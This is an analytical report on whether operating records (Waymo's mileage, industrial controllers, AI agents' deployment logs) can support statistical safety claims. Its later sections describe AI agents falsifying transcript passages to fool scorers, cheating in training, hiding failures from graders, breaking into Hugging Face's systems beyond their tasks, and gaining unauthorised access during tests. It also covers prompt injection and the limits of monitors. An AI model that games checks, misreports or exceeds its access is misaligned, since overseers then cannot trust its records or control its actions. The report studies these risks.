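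Zero deaths in 271.3 million miles would give a 95% upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and two would raise it to 2.32. The fair human benchmark is higher than 1.09, because a death in a two-car crash counts once against the miles of both cars in the national figure but in full against Waymo's miles alone in a comparison like this. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test for a difference in deaths, and it reports deaths only within the category of serious injury or worse.

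Waymo may be able to show a lower death rate than human drivers sooner than RAND's billions of miles suggest, because those figures assume a car 20% safer than people. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% lower, it would have a better than 80% chance of having no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, which would show an improvement at 95% confidence. Its published total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

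### Adding what engineers believed beforehand

RAND's calculation leaves out anything known about the car before it goes on the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, 2019) includes this knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the most pessimistic prior that fits a few stated beliefs.

Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any road driving, that the car's death rate is at most ε, a hundredth of the human rate H. In the worst case, the remaining belief is all on cars that are only just more dangerous than people, since these are the hardest bad cars to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

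θ exp(−εn) / [θ exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) exp(−Hn)].

Setting this to 95% gives the miles required:

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (H − ε).

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

An assessor who starts at 50% needs almost the same distance as in RAND's calculation, while one who starts at 90% needs only a quarter of it. After 271.3 million miles without a death, the second assessor's confidence would rise to 99.4%. With a single death over the same distance, it would fall to 63% or less, because a car a hundred times safer than human drivers should hardly ever be in a fatal crash. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the assessor counts a death in which the car was standing still.

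Simulation is one possible source of the prior confidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are relevant evidence, but their reliability depends on the simulator's accuracy.

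Zhao and colleagues also tried to allow for changes in the software by fitting reliability-growth models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which human safety drivers sometimes took over from the car. Because they did not trust any single model, they checked how well each had predicted later data and corrected its forecasts accordingly. They recommended using the result to help plan tests.

### Why crashes reach the record

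Since 2021, a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. Waymo had to report the crash because an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital.

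Besides the company, other drivers, passengers, police and insurers notice a collision, and the car's sensors record it. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later. The reporting rate for injury crashes must be close to 100%, far higher than the maker of the factory controllers could expect.

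A company's crash report can omit the most serious part of a crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

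Omitting the dragging would not have changed a table of crash rates, because the crash itself was on file. But another driver had largely caused the initial collision, whereas the dragging revealed a systematic fault. The software had misclassified the collision and did not detect that a person was under the car. Bystanders made the crash impossible to hide, but the regulator still needed the company's data to understand what had happened.

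### Faults that did not cause crashes

Waymo filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles. Several later recalls concerned dangerous behavior that barely affected the crash rates because it had caused few or no collisions.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and moved it on. Waymo found the first case through its own monitoring on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet had received the release. Police issued 12 citations before the correction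 reached every car in November. Austin school officials then counted at least five more illegal passes after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

Driving before 20 August could not have revealed that fault, because the behavior did not exist yet. Waymo still adds up the miles from all its releases, and argues that researchers do the same for technologies such as automatic braking. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far, but much weaker for judging the next release. Under the strict rule that a new version starts from zero, most of the 271.3 million miles would not count.

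The fleet is now large enough to test a single software release for some outcomes. At the pace of early 2026, it drives about 23 million miles in six weeks. Human drivers would have about five serious crashes over that distance, or 0.21 per million miles. If a release had none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 0.13 per million miles, which is below the human rate. Six weeks is too short to test for deaths, because 23 million miles is less than a tenth of RAND's minimum.

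Other faults had been in the software for years. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists affected software going back to March 2022. As an interim measure, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. A company that controls where its product goes can remove a dangerous input from the operational profile within a day, which a controller manufacturer cannot do. But the changed service then differs slightly from the one that built up the safety record.

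The freeway recalls are the clearest example of a safety record that did not carry over to different roads. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways because its cars had driven few miles on them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 times cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. Five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day near San Francisco. The cars were running identical software and meeting the same signs and cones, so these events are closer to two or three independent failures than to 13.

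Waymo stopped its freeway service, updated the software and resumed the service on 25 June. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. Two more recalls followed, for closed freeway lanes and for traffic that police direct by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

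Under ISO 26262, incidents that could have led to harm would count against a proven-in-use claim, even without a crash. Unlike crashes, these incidents often have no victim or insurer to report them, so the public learns of many only through the company, a police citation or a passing driver's video.

### What standards and regulators do with the data

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, and measurements in service that test whether the argument still holds. It sets no number of miles that can replace other evidence. If a safety case assumes that cars wait for school buses, each illegal pass is evidence against it, even if no one is hurt. Waymo says it follows a similar practice, using its safety case to decide whether a release is ready and crash statistics afterwards to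 check that the process works.

US regulators mainly use field data to restrict a service or order corrections. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar it from the state's freeways until the company corrects the problems. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The state's order applied only to freeways, so the cars could still carry passengers on the city streets where Waymo has compared its crash rates with those of human drivers.

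## AI agents: what a deployment log would have to show

AI agents do many different jobs, so deciding what to count is harder than it is for driverless taxis, which all do one job and whose crashes are easy to recognise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent is usually built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. The model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request.

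Suppose the chemical company has an agent that reads maintenance reports, checks the stock of spare parts and orders whatever is missing. A session starts when a technician gives the agent a job and ends when the agent finishes or the technician gives up. After a year without a serious mistake, somebody proposes also letting the agent change the reactor's alarm limits. The operating history supporting that proposal would be the agent's deployment log, the record that its provider or user keeps of sessions, actions and outcomes.

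### What the logs contain

*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends recording who made each request, which tool the agent chose, the exact inputs, the result and any override by a human operator. A log can also include approvals, interruptions and reversals, such as a technician cancelling an order the agent placed.

Anthropic studied two sets of records. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. The second came from Claude Code, its programming agent, whose sessions Anthropic could follow from start to finish. In the table, a turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.

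| Measure | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | Claude Code | Over 45 minutes, up from under 25 three months earlier |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | Claude Code | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
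| Tool calls with at least one apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Tool calls with a human apparently involved | API | 73% |
| Actions that appear irreversible | API | 0.8% |

These figures cover late 2025 and early 2026, and use has been changing quickly. Claude itself classified the API calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

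A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### The case for crediting the logs

If 235,000 people each used an agent for 20 hours a week, they would accumulate in less than four weeks the 17.5 million hours that the five hundred factory controllers took four years to reach. They would also be doing real work, with untidy files and unclear instructions that a test designer might not have thought of.

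An agent's logs can be far more detailed than a plant's maintenance records. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent's success rate means little until somebody reads what the agent did. An agent that fixes a bug may have worked out the cause, or it may have copied the fix from the project's history. Both count as successes, but only an agent that worked out the cause is likely to fix the next bug.

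Engineers can also replay a saved session, whereas a plant can't replay a past emergency shutdown. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested how much this helps a company that wants to change an agent already in use. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied Waymo's road tests.) Their agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes do no damage, and a second model gave each proposed tool call a risk score. Every call went ahead in the logged sessions, and the researchers asked what would have happened if a gate had blocked the high-scoring calls.

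If the gate ends the session at the first high score, the log is nearly enough to estimate its effect, because the session would have been the same up to that point. But if the gate refuses the call and lets the agent try again, the log doesn't record what the agent would do next. From 7,200 logged sessions, Zhao and colleagues could establish only that harm would still occur in 24.4% to 34.5% of sessions with one such gate, and in 10.0% to 45.1% with another. They then restored the sandbox to its state just before each refusal and ran the agent from there. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, close to the 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests, using 15% of the agent calls needed to test both gates live. Harm here meant breaking a rule of the sandbox, so the percentages are not accident rates for ordinary use.

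*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists logs as evidence for a safety case, provided they are recent, authentic and traceable to a version of the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that, as in older industries, a safety case applies only to a given use in a given operating environment. Insurers and certifiers are also interested in agents. Zhao and colleagues cite 2026 announcements of insurance for ElevenLabs agents and of AIUC-1 certification for the coding tool Cursor. They conclude that existing logs are often not enough to approve a change, and that companies should decide in advance which details to log and which states to save.

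Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle learned software whose internal workings nobody can analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. In a mailing-list message about software in general, *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, Ladkin (2025) cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper as showing that statistics cannot positively establish SIL 2, 3 or 4. That reading is too broad, since Littlewood and Strigini have denied setting any general limit. The harder question for agents is whether their deployment logs meet the conditions for a statistical claim.

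### Choosing a unit and defining a failure

Suppose a provider has logged ten million sessions with no serious failures. Each session lasts three minutes and contains 20 tool calls, and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. If every unit counts as an independent trial, the zero-failure rule gives four different bounds.

| Unit | Amount in the log | 95% bound on serious failures per unit |
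|---|---|---|
| Session | 10 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tool call | 200 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Irreversible action | 1.6 million | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hour | 500,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The hourly figure is in the SIL 1 band. A salesperson would quote the figure per tool call, which a reader could mistake for an hourly rate in the SIL 3 band.

The choice of unit matters most when the new job is longer than the old ones. If changing the alarm limits takes 200 tool calls instead of 20, the bound per session is still 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, but the bound per call implies 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ for the whole job. Hours are a poor unit because a faster model does more in an hour, and several agents can work at once. Irreversible actions are the closest equivalent to demands on a safety function, since nobody can undo a mistake in one.

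Sessions are usually the best unit for a statistical claim, because everything the agent receives from start to finish can count as one input, like everything a controller receives between two resets. But a provider may be unable to count sessions. Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong together, so it analysed tool calls one at a time, which gave jobs with many calls more weight in its results.

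Someone also has to define a serious failure. A controller's specification states which outputs are wrong, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists the lack of an advance specification among the problems of checking AI. Some cases are obvious, such as when a coding agent deleted a company's production data in 2025. For the rest, the definition has to be precise enough to apply the same way every time. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests simulated an airline's booking system and counted as harm any booking change that broke the airline's written policy. The chemical company could similarly count any order above a certain value, as long as it chose the value before looking at the log.

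Interruptions are not a good substitute for a record of failures. In Anthropic's data, users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, probably because they had stopped approving each action in advance.

The log should record when harm occurred as well as whether it did. A new gate that would stop an agent at step 2 would prevent a rule violation at step 3 but not one at step 1. With harm recorded at each step, Zhao and colleagues could show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate kept harm to at most 6.4% of sessions. Without that information, the lowest limit they could show was 15.9%.

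### The same agent in the same conditions

The sessions must come from the configuration that will do the new job. An agent's configuration includes the model version, the standing instructions in its prompt, its tools and permissions, and anything it has saved in memory. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends reviewed and numbered releases, partly so that notes the agent writes cannot silently change how it behaves.

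The log's operational profile also has to match the intended use. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Programmers can test an agent's code before using it, so a good record in programming is weak evidence about how well an agent would handle alarm limits.

The people who supervise an agent are also part of its operating conditions. If technicians have checked every order for a year, a clean log is evidence about the agent and the technicians together, much as the Therac-20's record depended on its interlocks. Supervision also varies with the task: Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. If the agent will change alarm limits on its own, the log has to show which actions somebody approved and which nobody checked.

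Telling an agent about its supervision may change its behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 sessions, more often than a replay of the earlier logs had predicted.

Some logged actions may not be real. Anthropic can't tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests. Such sessions should not count as operating experience, just as the time a spare controller spends in a warehouse should not.

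### Why sessions are not independent

Tool calls within a session affect each other. The model's input at each step normally includes what has happened so far, so one misread part number can spoil every later step. Counting sessions instead of tool calls solves this problem only if every session starts from the same state. An agent with a memory may save a wrong part number and order the wrong part every week until somebody deletes the note. A thousand sessions that share that memory are closer to one long run than to a thousand independent trials.

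Agents that work together can share a problem through the files they use. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one agent worked for up to seven steps, and a second agent then continued in the same workspace for up to eight. Cases where both agents broke the rules were four times as common as they would have been if their failures were independent. The second agent had a harm rate of 17.8% when tested alone in a clean workspace, but 11.5% when it followed the first agent. The separate test overstated the harm rate here, but it could understate the rate for an agent that inherits a messier workspace.

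Attackers cause a different problem because they choose the inputs. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to make an agent reveal data or place an order. In Ladkin's urn, where black balls are the inputs that make a program fail, ordinary use is like drawing a ball blindly. An attacker who has found a black ball can draw it every time and send the same input to every customer, so a long record of ordinary use puts no bound on how often that will happen.

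Failures can also cluster by type of task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

Some drop is inevitable, since even four independent tries with a 97% success rate would all succeed only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. The errors were also very uneven, with 73% of wrong answers involving visual perception. A customer whose agent reads photographs of gauges could have many more failures than one whose agent reads typed reports. Kelly and colleagues tested models on single questions rather than testing agents, and they built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so their percentages are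 not failure rates for ordinary use.

### Ten million sessions from 10,000 customers

Suppose the ten million sessions came from 10,000 customers with 1,000 sessions each. Assume that the log contains every failure, that none were serious, and that the correlation between serious failures in any two sessions from the same customer is 0.05. All these inputs are invented. A customer who has just had a serious failure would then have about a 5% chance of another in the next session.

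The design effect, which measures how much similar experience reduces the value of a sample, is

1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.05 = 50.95.

Dividing ten million by 50.95 gives about 196,000 effective sessions. The 95% bound rises from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ serious failures per session. At those rates, the expected number of failures over the next ten million sessions rises from 3 to about 150.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sessions | 95% bound per session |
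|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 5.0 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 910,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.05 | 196,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.2 | 50,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

As with the factory shutdowns, the bound depends on how failures are spread across customers. With a beta distribution instead of a few failure-prone customers, the bound is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, still 13 times the bound for independent sessions.

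Adding customers helps much more than adding sessions from the same customers. Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions had fewer than two per person. At a correlation of 0.05 within each person's sessions, the sample would be equivalent to about 386,000 independent sessions, nearly twice the equivalent number for the ten million sessions. This estimate is optimistic because colleagues often share instructions and tools. The design effect also leaves out any cause that affects all customers at once, such as a faulty model update.

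The 196,000 effective sessions would be enough for SIL 3 under Annex D of IEC 61508 if each were a demand on a safety function, but ordering a spare part is not such a demand. If none of the ten million sessions involved alarm limits, the log contains no direct evidence about the new job, whatever the correlation.

### What the standards say about AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC reported in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and that some explicitly prohibited it. IEC 61511, for example, bans AI in a SIL 2 logic solver justified by prior use. ISO/IEC also warned that if a model keeps learning in use, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. An agent that adds to its own memory could have the same problem, even if the model never changes.

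The third edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI through three "software technology classes", which IEC's draft of part 4 defines. Broadly, engineers can develop class I technology under existing standards, class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified adequate methods for class III. IEC's 2025 draft of part 1 applies to class I and, together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II. It mentions class III only in a note about the hardware that runs the software. IEC has finished voting on parts 1, 3 and 7 but has not yet published part 1.

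An agent built on a large language model seems closest to class III, because nobody can check its behaviour against a complete specification. If so, the draft gives the chemical company no way to put the agent inside a SIL-rated function, however good its log is. The draft allows exemptions from some requirements based on dependable field experience, but only for low-complexity systems, which excludes the agent.

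TS 22440 is also unfinished. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that the first part will set requirements for AI within safety functions, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI that helps develop safety functions. ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the third part, which gives examples, in April 2026. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*. Kindermann wanted developers to manage requirements and configurations and give solid proof that their concept is valid, instead of cheering when a system "showed nice behaviour".

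Braband and Schäbe's earlier proposal, in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), would give operating records a more direct role. It would use part of a SIL's allowance for dangerous random failures to cover an AI component's errors. If a SIL 2 function is allowed 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and the designers assign half of that to the AI, then by the zero-failure rule they would need about 6 million failure-free hours to support the AI's share at 95% confidence. Many providers could collect that many hours, but the hours would have to come from the same agent doing the same job.

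A more practical option is to keep the agent outside the safety function. The agent could propose new alarm limits, while a small conventional program rejects any value outside a fixed range. The company would then certify that program in the usual way. The agent's log would still be useful for showing how often the program must reject a proposed value. If that happens once a year or more on average, the program has to meet the hourly target for high-demand operation.

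## AI agents: failures that deployment logs miss

A range check can stop an agent from setting an alarm limit of 400°C, but it accepts 185°C when the correct limit is 170°C. The deployment log then contains a completed session, an accepted value and no error message. Nobody learns of the mistake unless an engineer recalculates the limit or the vessel overheats.

Other failures also leave a log that looks normal. An agent may report that it checked the stock of a spare part when it never did. A technician may spot a wrong order, correct it in a minute and tell nobody. The log then shows an order and a later edit, just as it would if the agent had been right and the plans had changed. Some harm comes long after the session. A programming agent may leave a security hole in the code that links the controllers to the company's network. The session can end with every test passed, and an attacker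 may find the hole a year later.

Automated tests are a common way to decide whether an agent succeeded, but they can pass work that an expert would reject. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, gave a Claude model 18 real programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but human reviewers found none of it ready to use unchanged. Many of the problems were in formatting, documentation and test coverage. Today's models are far better, so the percentages are out of date.

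Misreporting by agents is harder to measure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, reports that about 25 of 44 incidents involved deception, five of which could have fooled a closer review. It also reports cheating in at least 16% of successful long runs. Somebody noticed all 44 incidents, so they probably underrepresent the deceptions that worked.

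### What a revert rate can reveal

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program. If the change causes trouble, it can be undone with another pull request, called a revert. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 developers were producing 2.09 times as many pull requests each, and about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

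He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If a change breaks the login page, customers complain within hours, and undoing the change is the quickest repair. But a faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a correction, and people may never notice a security hole.

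People were also looking at the code less closely.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A revert rate depends on both how often changes are faulty and how often people find the faults. If 5% of changes are faulty and people eventually undo 40% of those, the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share doubled to 10%, but people found and undid only 20% of the faulty changes because fewer people had read the code, the revert rate would still be 2%.

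Growth also lowers the measured fault rate. The company's monthly total of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If that growth was steady, a fault that takes six months to appear is counted against a monthly total about 65% larger than the one for the month it came from.

He et al. also looked for bug fixes soon after AI-written changes. Over the next 14 days, the developers who submitted those changes were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The check is coarse because the data did not list the files each change affected, and two weeks is a short time for a latent fault to appear. He et al. acknowledge that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

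Review has become thinner at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. In June 2026, human reviewers left 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on pull requests with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on other pull requests.

### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

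In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a great deal of evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated for METR, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack, and the transcripts contained reasoning in which agents recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

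OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack peaked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity, and a day later its staff found that their own agents were responsible.

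OpenAI had an earlier chance to catch the problem. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, along with internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. The leaders handling a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the board, and testing resumed. As with Fujitsu's log of Horizon errors, some people had seen the evidence, but it did not reach the people who needed it.

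About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained passages that agents had falsified, always on a small scale, to get an automated scorer to rate the exercises as properly completed. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the activity.

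These tests ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so they do not show how often customers' agents misbehave. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. Rein still recommends treating an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protecting the systems that store them. If an agent could have edited its own operating history, that history is much weaker evidence.

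### Why training can make failures harder to see

An AI agent's training may favour failures that look normal. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a set of tests, another model or a person) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Failures the grader detects become rarer, but an undetected failure scores as well as a success. By contrast, a factory controller that misreads a temperature does so whether or not anyone is checking, and nothing in its development favoured misreadings that look normal.

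Suppose an agent fails in 10% of sessions before training, and the checks catch half of those failures. Training then removes 90% of the failures the checks catch and none of the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the checks catch | 5% | 0.5% |
| Failures that the checks miss | 5% | 5% |
| All failures | 10% | 5.5% |
| Share of failures detected | 50% | 9% |

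The agent's recorded failures have fallen by 90%, but its actual failures have fallen by less than half. An assessor who still used the old detection rate of 50% would estimate that 1% of sessions fail, when the true figure is 5.5%.

The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on how closely the checks used in deployment resemble those used in training. There is some evidence of the underlying tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and that the training then reinforced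 it.

A better grader reduces the problem because it gives fewer failures a high score. But a provider cannot measure the detection rate once and apply it to every later model, because each round of training may lower it.

### How far monitoring supports a claim of low risk

*Risk Report* (Anthropic, August 2026) concludes that Anthropic's models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. One supporting claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, which is close to an operating-history argument. Other supporting claims concern tests of the models, how Anthropic trained them, and monitoring and other safeguards that would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often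 than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's risk rating but not with much of the support for it. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

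If limited ability is the main reason for the low rating, a more capable model cannot inherit it.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company has since begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, which should let later reviewers examine the monitoring more directly.

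Access alone may not be enough. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A controller manufacturer, by contrast, has to state a number of operating hours and a SIL.

The share of activity a monitor covers is one part of its detection rate that is fairly easy to measure. METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If failures are spread evenly across the traffic, the monitor could detect at most 75% to 94% of them. A monitor that caught half of the failures in the eligible traffic would detect between 38% and 47% of all failures.

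### Ten million sessions at 10% detection

Nobody has published a detection rate for serious failures in ordinary use of agents. If it is 10% for the ten million clean sessions from 10,000 customers, dividing the 95% bound by 0.1, as for the factory controllers, raises it from 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ serious failures per session, assuming the sessions are independent. With a correlation of 0.05 between sessions from the same customer, the bound rises from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. At that rate, the next ten million sessions would include about 1,500 serious failures.

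The last figure may be too pessimistic, depending on why failures go unrecorded. If most customers never have a serious failure and a few have one in about 5% of their sessions, each of those few would have about 50 failures in 1,000 sessions. If each failure independently has a 10% chance of being logged, the chance that all 50 go unrecorded is less than 1%. The clean log would then be good evidence that there are very few such customers, and the bound would stay at about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

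If instead one customer in ten reports every failure and the other nine report none, the average detection rate is still 10%, but the bound really is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A provider should therefore find out which customers ever report problems, since adding sessions from customers who never report them would not strengthen the claim.

### Raising the detection rate

The most direct remedy is for experts to audit a random sample of sessions. If they examined one session from each of 3,000 customers and found no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate would be 10⁻³ per session, however poor the log was. At half an hour per session, the audit would take 1,500 hours. Supporting a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ would take a million audits, and more if the experts missed any failures. A more practical approach is to concentrate on irreversible actions and use more common, less serious mistakes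 to estimate how many failures the log misses.

AI can read far more sessions than people can, but a search may leave out the ones that matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The scan left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic discovered those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR.

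Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four cases already known and no others as serious. The wider coverage is reassuring, but finding all four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 47%. The test was also easy, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

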